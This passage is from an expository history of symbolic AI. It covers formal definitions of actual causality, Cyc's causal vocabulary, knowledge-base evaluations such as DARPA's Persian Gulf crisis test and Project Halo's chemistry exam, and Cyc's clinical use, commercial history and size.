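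In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proved that any part of a cause under the new definition was already a cause under both older ones. He wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. In practice, the researchers tested definitions on small stories and changed them when the answers clashed with intuition. Hanks and McDermott had complained in 1986 that people were choosing circumscription axioms in the same way.

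### Causes in the situation calculus

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, blamed many of the troublesome stories on the language of structural models. Such models have variables but no objects or quantifiers, and they do not distinguish an event from a lasting condition, or an action from its absence. They also ignore the order in which things happened. Batusov and Soutchanski therefore started from successor state axioms and a narrative, σ, which lists the actions that really took place. An action α, done in situation σ′, is an achievement cause of a condition φ if φ was false before it and has been true ever since:

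```
¬φ(σ′) ∧ ∀s [ do(α, σ′) ≤ s ≤ σ → φ(s) ]
```

Here ≤ means "is the same as or earlier than". This finds only the last cause in the chain. To find earlier causes, one works out what had to be true for α to be possible and to bring about φ, then looks for the action that made it true.

The method works well on the Yale shooting story. Suppose the gun is initially unloaded, and somebody loads it, waits and shoots. The shot made "Fred is not alive" true. By the successor state axiom for *Alive*, the shot has this result exactly when Fred is already dead or the gun is loaded. The loading made this condition true. It needed no earlier action to do so, so the chain ends with two causes, loading and shooting, and excludes the wait.

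The method does not rely on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a backup who never acts presents no difficulty. In one example, an assassin poisons a man's coffee, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The narrative contains only the poisoning and the man drinking the coffee, and both are causes of his death. The method can also find the causes of conditions that no list of true-or-false variables could express in general, such as a block being on top of *some* other block. If somebody moves the block from the table to one block and then to another, the first move is the cause, because the condition stays true during the second.

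When a story leaves the order of events open, which event counts as the cause may depend on the order one chooses. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a forest fire, whichever came first is the cause. Batusov and Soutchanski used an automatic translation of structural models into the situation calculus to connect this approach with Halpern's 2015 definition. They proved that a variable's value is a cause by itself under that definition if it is on the chain in every possible order, and part of a cause if it is on the chain in at least one.

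The two approaches part ways over a train. An engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks join up again, and the train arrives. Batusov and Soutchanski trace the arrival back to the train's passing the first junction. What had to hold before that was only that the switch was either flipped or not, which is always true, so the flip is not a cause. Now take a structural model:

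```
Left = Flip     Right = ¬Flip     Arrives = Left ∨ Right
```

Batusov and Soutchanski write that under the 2015 definition, too, the engineer's flip is not a cause here, but applying the definition's conditions to these equations gives the opposite result. If one undoes the flip and holds *Right* at its actual value, false, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so the flip was a cause. If the model instead has a single variable for which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause. Halpern and Pearl had acknowledged that two closely related models can give different answers. They considered this an advantage because the debate then becomes about which model describes the world better. But if a program has only one model, an arbitrary choice of variables can determine whose action it identifies as the cause.

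Batusov and Soutchanski dropped the "what if" element that many people consider central to causation. Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, restored it by giving a counterfactual definition in the same kind of theory. Other recent work achieves a similar result by removing the cause and any actions it pre-empted from the narrative, then checking that the outcome no longer follows.

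### Hobbs: the full list and the one thing people mention

Flipping a switch turns on the light only if the bulb works, the wiring is intact and the power station is running. Nobody could list all such conditions, which is the qualification problem again. Jerry Hobbs, who worked on language understanding at the University of Southern California, handled it by using two predicates. Hobbs (2005), in *Toward a Useful Concept of Causality for Lexical Semantics*, calls the full set of conditions and events a causal complex. If everything in it holds, the effect must follow, and nothing in it is irrelevant. The word *cause* he kept for the part that people mention:

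```
cause(c, e) → there is a causal complex K for e such that
              c is in K, and
              every other member of K is presumable or triggered by c
```

In other words, when people call c the cause of e, the remaining conditions can either be presumed or are triggered by c. When a person lets go of a vase and it falls and shatters, letting go is a cause of the shattering. The fall can't be presumed, but letting go triggers it. The formula gives only a necessary condition, because Hobbs did not believe that either notion had a definition.

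Reasoning with causal complexes gives certain conclusions, but it is hardly ever possible because nobody knows everything in the complex. Reasoning with *cause* is practical, though its conclusions are defeasible. For example, somebody who flips the switch may conclude that the light will go on, then have to withdraw that conclusion on learning of a power cut. Hobbs expected planning and explanation to rely mostly on *cause*, and fault-finding to need the causal complex, because a fault is a presumable condition that has failed.

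The same split explains why causes do not always form chains. Taking the engine out of a car makes it lighter, and making a car lighter makes it faster, but taking out the engine does not make it faster. A working engine is a presumable condition of the second step, and the first step removes it. Causes do form a chain when the two causal complexes are consistent. Hobbs's account also covers the case of a traveller who dies of thirst after one enemy poisons his canteen and another secretly drills a hole in it. The poison could kill him only if there was water left to drink, so the poisoner's causal complex was never complete and the hole was the cause.

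Hobbs wanted his account of causation to support language understanding, because causation is often implicit in language. "I don't own a TV. I would watch it" makes sense only if owning a TV would cause the speaker to watch it, which is a reason not to own one. He looked at 120 uses of "would" and found that in 101 of them the surrounding text stated the condition that "would" depended on. He admitted that he could not separate causation from implication in a principled way. A stapler on a sheet of paper causes the paper not to blow away, but only implies that the paper is under the stapler.

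### Cyc's causal vocabulary

Cyc's builders did not look for one definition. They added a relation for each causal idea that their rules needed, in a vocabulary that had reached nearly 15,000 predicates by the middle of the 2000s. The published examples that Matuszek and colleagues give include these:

| CycL name | What it relates |
|---|---|
| *causes* | one event to another that it brings about |
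| *causes-Underspecified* | a cause to its effect, in some unspecified sense |
| *causalActors* | an event to an agent that brought it about |
| *providesMotiveFor* | a situation to an agent, a type of event and the agent's role in it |
| *increases-Generic* | a situation to something that it makes greater, such as a likelihood |
| *catalyst* | a chemical reaction to a substance that assists it and remains unchanged |

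In the description of Luther's book-burning, Luther performed an unnamed event that *causes* the burning of the document. The event might be holding a flame to the paper or throwing it on a fire. Cyc can infer that Luther was responsible for the burning without identifying the event.

A single relation would not do, because different conclusions follow from different kinds of causal statement. If an event causes a fire, there is a fire. A motive is weaker, as one of Cyc's rules shows. In simplified notation it comes to this:

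```
providesMotiveFor(s, a, T, r)
    → increases-Generic(s, "a has role r in some event of type T", likelihood)
```

A situation that gives somebody a motive to play a certain part in a certain kind of event makes it more likely that such an event will happen with that person in that part. An heir's debts may make a murder more likely, but a program that treated the debts as a cause in the sense of *causes* would infer that a murder had happened. CycL also constrains the types of a predicate's arguments. In English, agents, events and situations can all be causes, but in CycL the author has to decide which is meant. *causes-Underspecified* is for authors who cannot decide, and another rule turns it into *causalActors* when the cause is an agent and the effect is a situation.

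*Causality*, a draft book chapter that builds on Hobbs's account, defines a similar variety of causal relations in terms of one another. One event *prevents* another if it causes the other not to happen, and *allows* the other if it does not prevent it. A condition *enables* an effect if its absence would cause the effect's absence. An event *tends to cause* an effect if the rest of the causal complex is merely likely. Unlike with a list of separate predicates, somebody who knows what *cause* means can work out the other relations, but they all then depend on the definition of *cause*, which itself depends on what is presumable.

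### What the definitions leave open

Hobbs gave rough guides to what counts as "presumable" but never defined it. People ignore conditions that nearly always hold, unless their failure would be a disaster, as when somebody fires a cartridge that is probably a blank. They favour as causes things that somebody can control, and the last event to occur. These guides can conflict. For example, only about one virus in a million does any damage, yet people say that a virus causes influenza. The later chapter adds the sentence "gravity is the cause of my desk staying on the floor", in which the cause is as presumable as anything could be. The chapter suggests that people pick out whatever they are currently treating as a problem, but spelling this out would require a theory of human thought.

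In Halpern and Pearl's models, the modeller chooses which variables can be causes. Oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire if it is treated as a background variable or left out, but somebody studying fires on Mount Everest would include it. Halpern (2008) argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that structural equations are not enough by themselves, and added defaults about what is normal. *Background default knowledge and causality ascriptions* uses only defaults, without equations. Under its definition, an event causes an outcome if one would not normally expect the outcome but would expect it once the event has occurred. An event that only makes the outcome less surprising facilitates it. Experiments with people supported the distinction between causing and facilitating.

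Prevention shows what normality can add. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but no one has poisoned it, and the man survives. He would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote:

```
Survives = NoPoison ∨ Antidote
```

This has the same form as the equation for the fire that either lightning or a match could start. Most people would call the match at least a partial cause of the fire, but would not say that the antidote saved the man. A definition based only on the equations cannot treat the two differently. With Halpern's addition, a possibility counts only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so the imaginary case in which the antidote matters does not count. Batusov and Soutchanski approach prevention through maintenance causes, which are actions that protect a condition from a later threat. Since nobody poisoned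 the coffee, the antidote did not protect the man from anything. They combined maintenance causes with achievement causes in a 2017 paper, and *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2019) lists both as parts of a general definition.

The approaches differ more sharply over omissions. Hobbs wanted to say that a missing signature makes a contract invalid, and in his theory the absence of a signature is a state like any other. But many other things are absent too, such as a royal seal that would have made the contract valid by another route, and nobody calls the lack of a seal the cause. "Presumable" and "normal" both give the right answer here, since contracts normally have signatures but not royal seals. In Batusov and Soutchanski's theory, only actions in the narrative can be causes, so omissions never are. This keeps the theory simple, but a nurse's failure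 to give a medicine can count as a cause only if the narrative includes it as an action.

The author also chooses the level of detail. People say that a vase broke because it hit the floor, and do not mention the stresses inside the china. *Causality* defines a direct cause as one with no intermediate cause, and notes that this depends on how finely events are described. Driving home can be described as a single action, a series of turns or a series of pressures on the pedals. The definition therefore gives an answer for each level but does not determine which level to use, and as the train example shows, changing the level can change who counts as a cause.

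All these definitions start from a causal model that somebody has already built. Halpern and Pearl said they aimed to interpret questions about particular events using general causal knowledge, not to reduce causation to something else. Data can supply some of that knowledge, but not all of it. In the 1960s the tobacco industry suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Pearl showed that data on smoking and cancer alone fit that model as well as one in which smoking causes cancer. If researchers also measure tar in the lungs, they can calculate the effect of smoking even if such a gene exists, but they must assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar, which these data cannot establish.

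The supply of knowledge for causal reasoning about everyday subjects has hardly improved. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of more than 50 researchers for *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. They observe that causal reasoning still relies on an external source for part of its knowledge of the world. They thought that language models might help to write down such foundational knowledge, including knowledge of causes, but that few people had yet explored this.

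## 1997 to 2014: knowledge bases tested on questions

Logicians had mostly chosen their own test cases, such as the loaded gun and the suitcase with two latches. From 1997, the US defence research agency DARPA and a private company, Vulcan, paid teams to encode knowledge and then tested the resulting systems on questions other people had written. Later, a hospital in Cleveland used Cyc to answer its doctors' questions about patient records.

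A system could fail such a test for three reasons. The knowledge base might lack something the answer depended on. The formal version of the question might not mean the same as the English one. Or the inference engine might run out of time or try the wrong approach.

### A crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases project ran for three years, until 1999, with $34 million and more than 15 contractors. It aimed for knowledge bases of about a million axioms that people could build quickly and reuse for other tasks. In one test, on crisis management, a system had to answer an intelligence analyst's questions about an invented scenario in which hostilities between Saudi Arabia and Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

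The contractor that set the test published about 100 sample questions and templates for generating new ones. One template was for questions about the risks or rewards a country or organisation would face if it took a certain kind of action. The templates allowed billions of questions, so no team could prepare an answer to each. The answer key listed economic sanctions and a limited military response among the risks of closing the strait. Two companies, SAIC and Teknowledge, led the teams that built the systems. The first big test took place in June 1998.

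SRI, which worked on SAIC's team, started from an upper ontology of about 3,000 general terms taken from Cyc. It answered questions with a first-order theorem prover, as it had with QA3 thirty years earlier. One question was "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000), in *Using Prior Knowledge*, give a formal version, which in simplified notation comes to this:

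```
∃a [ After(a, ShahsReign) ∧ Attack(a)
     ∧ Uses(a, BallisticMissile) ∧ By(a, Iran) ]
```

The prover has to find an attack that Iran carried out with a ballistic missile after the Shah's reign. The ontology already had terms for weapons, for who performs an action and for the order of events. SRI added terms for ballistic missiles and the Shah's reign. Translating "launched" as *attack* sensibly excludes test firings, but the formula leaves out "in wartime", so a peacetime missile attack would also produce the answer "yes".

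Questions about risk required statements about causes. SRI used the predicates *causes*, *enables* and *prevents*, and two more for who gains and who loses from an action. In simplified notation, one of its rules was:

```
performs(x, a) ∧ causes(a, b) ∧ harms(b, x) → risk(b, a)
```

Under one rule, sanctions are a risk of sponsoring a terrorist attack if sponsoring it causes other countries to impose sanctions and those sanctions harm Iran. A second rule covers actions that prevent something that would have benefited the agent. The rules work only if somebody has entered what causes what. They also treat risks oddly, because SRI reserved *causes* for effects that definitely follow, whereas a risk might not happen.

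### How much the teams could reuse

In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (1999), Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues proposed a simple measure of reuse. If a task needs n terms and k of them are already in a knowledge base, the reuse rate is k/n. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

After two years, SRI's knowledge base had 22,902 axioms. The upper ontology supplied 22 per cent of the terms in its statements about classes and argument types, and 29 per cent of the terms in its if-then rules. Chaudhri and colleagues found somewhat lower rates when they counted only the axioms that the system used to answer questions. These rates measure only the reuse of vocabulary. The upper ontology contained no if-then rules, and SRI did not use the rules in the larger portion of Cyc that participants also received. The project's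 teams therefore wrote their own rules, which a system needs to draw most of its conclusions.

Reuse also took effort. SRI had to convert the ontology to its own notation, study it, and extract the part it needed, which in the first year was 446 of 16,434 axioms. When SRI and a group at Stanford merged their knowledge bases, they found that one group had represented support for a terrorist attack as a special class of action, and the other as a relation between actions. They had to meet to choose one. Chaudhri and colleagues observed that knowledge engineers, the specialists who write knowledge bases, prefer their own representations to other people's.

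DARPA's next project, Rapid Knowledge Formation, was meant to let subject experts enter their knowledge with less help from knowledge engineers. One of its tests used about ten pages of a biology textbook and a set of questions on them. The questions did not come from an established exam, which made it hard to say what a good score would be.

### Project Halo's chemistry exam

Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could tutor students and help researchers across the sciences. It began a six-month pilot in 2002 to find out what existing technology could do. Three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. The pages contained nearly 100 laws and covered quantities in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan chose these pages because questions about them required long chains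 of reasoning but hardly any reasoning about uncertainty or understanding of diagrams.

The exam followed the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) tests that American secondary-school students take for university credit. According to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a chemistry professor with long experience of AP tests wrote it. Vulcan locked the systems away before releasing the questions. The exam had 50 multiple-choice questions, 25 that mostly asked for calculations, and 25 "free-form" questions that asked for explanations or comparisons. Many had several parts, making 168 in all. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither gave anything away nor left anything out. Three other chemistry professors then marked each answer and, separately, the system's English explanation of it.

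Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, report the overall scores:

| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A library of general concepts | None | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc |
| Who supplied the chemistry | Four chemists, with knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers |
| Correct answers | 49% | 44% | 37% |
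| Explanations | 36% | 32% | 24% |

SRI's team included researchers from Boeing and the University of Texas. Its knowledge base consisted mainly of definitions of chemical terms and about 150 laws, each with its inputs, its output and a method for getting from one to the other. One question asks what happens when somebody mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. The system reasoned like this:

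1. Both substances are ionic compounds, so this is a metathesis reaction, in which two compounds exchange partners.
2. The exchange produces nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. According to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide is insoluble in water.
4. An insoluble product is a precipitate, so nickel hydroxide will precipitate, which is option d.

The program can apply the law in step 2 because it classified the reaction in step 1. Showing the steps lets a reader check them. Step 2 concludes that the reaction produces nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate, which is option c. A chemist could reject option c because sodium nitrate stays dissolved as separate ions, but the system's explanation omits this.

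SRI's 49 per cent corresponds to an AP grade of 3 out of 5, which is enough for credit at some American universities and close to the students' average of 2.82. Barker and colleagues caution that the exam covered only part of the syllabus, used imitations of AP questions and did not deduct marks for wrong answers. Specialists also translated the questions for the machines, while the students read them in English. SRI's system did best on multiple choice, with 70 per cent, where random guessing would score about 20 per cent. It scored 42 per cent on calculation and 35 per cent on the free-form questions.

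Each Halo team spent roughly $10,000 per textbook page, or about $700,000 in total. SRI's team worked for 28 person-months, 15 of them on writing the chemistry in the formal language. The 28 person-months come to more than eight working days a page. In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues had hoped that one person could encode an encyclopedia paragraph in a day.

### Missing and mistaken knowledge

The teams sorted the marks they lost using a shared list of failure types. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004), in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, concluded that the list needed finer and more precise categories. The pilot's counts of each failure type are therefore unreliable, though individual errors are easier to interpret.

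Many errors resulted from knowledge engineers writing about a subject they did not know well. SRI's engineers entered the statement that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept electrons), which any chemist would know is false. They also assumed that every question requiring an ionic equation would be about substances in solution, but one was about a chemical heated to 300°C. SRI's chemists had condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws for the engineers. The other teams said afterwards that they would use chemists if they did it again.

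Ontoprise, a German company, first encoded the textbook without looking at Vulcan's 50 sample questions. Its system could then handle about 30 per cent of them, and the team revised the knowledge base until it could handle about 70 per cent. This supports Bobrow and Stefik's view that builders discover what is missing by running a program, whereas Hayes had wanted to write the knowledge down first. But the system scored only 44 per cent on the exam, so some of the improvement may have been specific to the sample questions. The exam's free-form section was also deliberately hard, which would have lowered the score in any case.

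Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the other two, but nobody could measure any advantage from the extra knowledge. Vulcan had expected it to help with the free-form questions, some of which needed a little common sense, but SRI's system did clearly better on them. This is evidence against the hope that a specialised program can fall back on general knowledge when its own rules fail. However, it comes from a single subject, SRI also had the chemists, and Cycorp's engineers may have lacked the time to connect the new chemistry to what Cyc already contained. SRI estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of its finished knowledge base came from its older library. The most useful part covered quantities and units of measurement.

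### Slow proofs and long explanations

On the day of the exam, Ontoprise's system took about two hours and SRI's about five. Cycorp's ran for more than twelve, crashed the server because of a memory fault, and continued after a restart until time ran out. After the teams repaired their programs, Ontoprise's needed nine minutes, SRI's 38 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours. The size of Cycorp's knowledge base accounts for some of the difference.

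Cycorp also lost marks because of how its program handled multiple-choice questions. It first tried to prove one of the five options, and if that failed, it tried to rule options out. Sometimes it returned several letters, which earned no marks. The other teams specified in advance which approach to use for each question. Cycorp scored just over 50 per cent on this section, against about 70 per cent for the others, and that gap accounts for nearly half of the roughly 20 marks by which it trailed SRI overall. On the calculation section it scored slightly higher than both other teams, so its engineers had apparently encoded the chemistry for calculations about as well as theirs had.

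The knowledge bases got low marks for explanation, although people often recommend them because they can show their reasoning. Cyc generated English from its proofs, including every step of the arithmetic, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The examiners seldom found mistakes in them but complained that the chemistry was hard to find. SRI's engineers wrote a short English text to go with each important rule and chose which steps to show. SRI's system gave the best explanations of the three, but the engineers had to write many rules twice, once in the formal language and once in English. The program could not check that the two versions agreed, so an explanation could misdescribe the reasoning behind an answer.

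### Questions that ask why and how

All three systems did very badly on five questions. Most of these asked for a cause or a procedure, or for the reason that a method works:

- Water makes several strong acids look equally strong, because all of them break up into ions completely. How would you find out which is strongest?
- Calculate the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid. If the result is unacceptable, why?
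- Why do solutions of nitric acid and phosphoric acid behave alike?
- Why may chemists simplify the equations for equilibrium, and when does this lead to serious errors?
- What is the difference between a 3 written after part of the formula HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it?

The phenol question shows what was missing. The usual formula estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions from the acid's equilibrium constant, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its concentration, 10⁻⁵:

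```
√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a pH of about 7.4
```

A pH above 7 means the solution is alkaline, which cannot be right for an acid in water. The formula includes only the hydrogen ions from phenol. Water also releases hydrogen ions, and in such a dilute solution they outnumber those from the acid. A program can apply the formula without representing this second cause. SRI's laws specified inputs, outputs and methods, but generally not why a method works or when it fails. The question about simplifying equations needs the same kind of knowledge.

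To compare the strong acids, one has to think of an experiment, such as dissolving them in a liquid that takes up hydrogen ions less readily than water does. This requires knowing what would happen under conditions that the question does not mention.

The comparison of nitric and phosphoric acid failed for a different reason. The knowledge bases contained the relevant facts, but the programs had no method for working out what two things have in common. They had the same trouble with the two meanings of the number 3. SRI's knowledge base treated subscripts and coefficients as different concepts, but nobody had written down how they differed. Adding more chemistry of the same kind would not have helped with either question.

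Halo's researchers later tried to work out such requirements before building a system. In *A Categorization of KR&R Methods for Requirement Analysis*, Chaudhri, Bredeweg and colleagues (2010) analysed about 500 questions in six subjects, from physics to US government, to identify the representation and reasoning methods needed to answer them.

### From English to a formal question

Since the teams had translated the pilot's questions themselves, the scores are weak evidence of how well a program could have translated them. The next phase of Halo had to address this. *Project Halo Update* describes that phase's system, AURA, which let experts in physics, chemistry and biology build a knowledge base so that other people could put new questions to it. Neither the experts nor the questioners would be specialists in logic. Having the experts build the knowledge base was meant to reduce the cost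 of encoding and the mistakes that knowledge engineers made.

*Capturing and Answering Questions Posed to a Knowledge-Based System* (Clark, Chaw and colleagues, 2007) explains that exam questions are hard to translate because their language is complicated and they often leave out things the reader is supposed to know. One question from the pilot, for example, mentions that air bags use sodium azide to produce gas quickly, then asks for the products of "the decomposition reaction". The reader has to infer that sodium azide is what decomposes, and that the air bag makes no difference to the chemistry. A program needs some common sense to understand the question, even if answering it takes only chemistry. Another Halo study, *Capturing a Taxonomy of Failures During Automatic Interpretation of Questions*, used questions from untrained users to catalogue the ways a program could misinterpret them.

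### Cyc at the Cleveland Clinic

Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital and research centre, had the user help with translation. Doctors at the clinic wanted to search the records of hundreds of thousands of patients for groups worth studying. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes a short query, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", but others were far longer. A pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart.

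Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues (2010), in *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries*, considered reliable translation of such questions well beyond the parsers of the time. Their system, the Semantic Research Assistant, divided the job into steps:

1. Cyc looks for words and phrases that it has concepts for, and discards meanings that are unlikely in medicine.
2. Each concept suggests fragments of CycL with some variables left open. For example, a type of heart valve suggests a fragment about an operation to implant one.
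3. The doctor sees the fragments as English phrases with blanks, and selects those that belong to the question.
4. Cyc combines the selected fragments into one query by working out which variables refer to the same thing.
5. It translates the query into database searches, combines the results and displays them in English.

Step 4 relies on the general knowledge in Cyc. Here are two fragments, slightly simplified:

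```
(and (isa ?TEST Echocardiogram)
     (patientTreated ?TEST ?PATIENT))

(and (cCFLeftVentricleEjectionFraction ?X ?Y)
     (patientTreated ?X ?W))
```

The first is about an ultrasound scan of a patient's heart. In the second, ?X is an examination of ?W, and ?Y is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumped out at each beat. There are six ways to pair a variable from the first fragment with one from the second. Cyc can rule out four of them, because a patient is not a scan and a measurement is neither. It therefore treats ?X as the scan and ?W as the patient:

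```
(and (isa ?TEST Echocardiogram)
     (patientTreated ?TEST ?PATIENT)
     (cCFLeftVentricleEjectionFraction ?TEST ?Y))
```

Some ambiguities remain. If a doctor asks for patients who had one event less than 30 days after another in 2009, the year might apply to either event. The system can draw both interpretations on a timeline so the doctor can see which is right.

Cyc also needed rules to connect doctors' words with the hospital's data. Doctors asked about patients with an enlarged left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, but the database recorded only the atrium's diameter. When the team asked the doctors what they meant by "enlarged", they settled on a diameter of more than 4.2 centimetres for men and 3.8 for women.

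Before the system, a doctor had to explain a question to a medically trained assistant, who passed it on to a database specialist. In email records of 900 requests, an answer took about a month on average. Lenat and colleagues report that with the new system it usually took between 5 and 50 minutes. They also compare 300 new questions a year with more than 2,000 queries a week, but the second figure includes sets of standard queries that the hospital ran repeatedly, such as 275 for its reports to a society of surgeons. They don't report how many answers were correct, but the time saved is large enough to suggest that doctors found the system useful.

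Reuse went much better here than in Halo. Cycorp enlarged Cyc by only about 2 per cent for the project, and each new question drew on hundreds of existing statements. Cycorp did not test a version without those statements, so some may have been unnecessary. The difference from Halo makes sense because the chemistry exam required specialised laws that Cyc did not have, whereas the hospital's patient records supplied most of the facts. Cyc had to interpret the question and find the right data, and general knowledge, such as the fact that a patient is a person and an operation is an event, helps with this.

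Extending the system to a new branch of medicine still took considerable work. For cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, the team was adding about 500 concepts and 6,500 assertions. About half the assertions were medical knowledge, and the other half recorded the words and codes people use for the new concepts.

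## 1995 to 2025: Cyc's later years, its rivals and the verdicts on it

In January 1995, as the MCC consortium wound down, Lenat turned the Cyc project into a company, Cycorp. He still wanted a program that could learn by reading, but with the original funding gone, he had to pay for it by selling what Cyc could already do. The Cleveland Clinic was one of the customers that kept Cyc going. Meanwhile, other groups were collecting common sense more cheaply, and critics had begun to ask what Cyc had achieved.

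### Who paid for Cyc

MCC had started the project with a budget of $50 million, according to Copeland. Cycorp won its first large government contract in 1996. In 2005 Lenat said that about half of the company's revenue since then had come from US government agencies. He said the rest had come from businesses, mostly for linking databases so that one query could search them all. The employees owned the stock, and the company had no debts. But Lenat admitted that only about half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction he thought it needed to go.

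In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) pieced together much of Cycorp's history from talks, press reports and archived web pages. He found detailed descriptions of only two applications, the Cleveland Clinic's system and the Terrorism Knowledge Base. Cycorp built the second for the US government between 2004 and 2008. It held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Intelligence specialists with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by correcting forms that the program had partly filled in. They built questions by choosing among fragments of CycL displayed in English, as the doctors in Cleveland did. In one published example, the question was which terrorists could learn to make which biological agents.

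Few details are known about Cyc's other uses. The search engine Lycos used Cyc to work out which sense of a word a user meant, but stopped in 2001. In the mathematics game MathCraft, schoolchildren teach a simulated classmate who makes mistakes, choosing their advice from options the program offers.

In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was more or less done, and that most of what was left to add was in special fields such as finance or cancer medicine. A new company, Lucid, was to bring Cyc to market. It was talking to banks and developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge. On its website, Cycorp now describes products for hospitals and supply chains, and an "Enterprise Knowledge Layer" that records experienced employees' knowledge before they leave. Lenat had started Cyc to get beyond expert systems, but at a 2018 meeting of pioneers of that field, a speaker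 from Cycorp called the company the last large expert-system company still in business.

### How large Cyc became

Published figures for Cyc's size differ partly because they count different things. Two of the rows below come from *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) and one comes from Cycorp's website, which does not date its figures.

| Count | Concepts | Statements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
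| Lenat, 1995 | 100,000 | 1 million | General assertions that people entered |
| OpenCyc, 2012 | 239,000 | 2 million | The free version, mostly classifications |
| ResearchCyc, 2016 | 500,000 | 5 million | The version for researchers |
| Full Cyc, 2017 | 1.5 million | 24.5 million | The whole knowledge base |
| Cycorp, undated | Over 1.5 million | Over 25 million | Explicitly stated axioms |
| Liu, 2025 | Not given | 30 million | All assertions, estimated from published figures |

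Cycorp also advertises trillions of "implicit" axioms, meaning conclusions that Cyc could draw if asked. The other counts leave these out, and in them a broad rule counts the same as a narrow fact. For example, the company cites the rule that pinching a conduit raises the pressure upstream and lowers it downstream. This rule covers blood in veins, oil in pipes and milkshakes in drinking straws, but it adds no more to the total than the statement that Rex is a dog.

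The project had taken 100 person-years by 1995 and about 600 by 2002, by which time it had cost $60 million. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the total at 2,000 person-years. Liu estimates the cost at $200 million, or nearly $7 per assertion, based on his figure of 30 million assertions. Cycorp cites "hundreds of millions" in research and development but gives no breakdown.

Lenat had expected the work to speed up as Cyc learned more, since the program could help with each new entry. On these figures, the average rose only from 10,000 assertions per person per year (a million in a person-century) to 12,500 (25 million in 2,000 person-years). Both averages include programming time, and the later one could hide a recent improvement. Liu calculates that the cost per assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but he suspects that the new entries were easier to write. A bank's existing rules, for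 example, take less effort to formalise than common knowledge about fruit. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output usually fell, because the work became less coherent and management gained more layers.

In 2001 Lenat forecast that volunteers on the internet would soon do most of the work of building Cyc. He expected them to enter ten million assertions in 2002, and thought Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows. In 2017 it had 25 million.

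### The free versions

The volunteers were supposed to work on OpenCyc, a free version that Cycorp first released in 2002 with 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. Anyone could copy and use the knowledge, but the inference engine came without its source code. ResearchCyc, which followed in 2006, was free to researchers and included more general rules and a large English dictionary.

Few outsiders built anything on them. Davis, a New York University computer scientist who had spent decades formalising common sense, observed that AI researchers who needed knowledge of the world turned to almost anything except Cyc, including Wikipedia and WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying to extract algebra from Wikipedia articles. By all reports, Cyc was hard for newcomers to use. In places its microtheories were nested 50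 levels deep, and even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to find the right one for a new assertion.

Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in early 2017, explaining that people had confused this fragment with Cyc itself. It had already taken most of its manuals and vocabulary lists off the web, and ResearchCyc ended in about 2019. Liu thinks the reasons were commercial, since the manuals disappeared just as the company turned to business customers. With these withdrawals, outsiders lost their main way of checking what Cyc could do.

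### One fact in three other notations

Researchers who wanted a store of common sense without Cyc's cost or restrictions had several alternatives. These differ most in what a program can infer from an entry, such as the fact that people use knives for cutting.

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is the closest to Cyc. Ian Niles and Adam Pease published it in 2001, and anyone can download it. Its authors write axioms in a language much like CycL, in which the fact might look like this:

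```
(=>
  (instance ?K Knife)
  (hasPurpose ?K
    (exists (?C)
      (and (instance ?C Cutting)
           (instrument ?C ?K)))))
```

In SUMO, the purpose of any knife is to be the instrument in some cutting. If the ontology also includes the fact that bread knives are knives, a theorem prover can infer the purpose of a particular bread knife. It cannot infer that anyone has ever cut anything with it, because the cutting appears only inside the purpose. Inferring that the knife's owner can slice a loaf would take further axioms about purposes, abilities and bread. SUMO therefore offers the same kind of inference as Cyc and needs the same kind of labour, but it is much smaller, with tens of thousands of terms.

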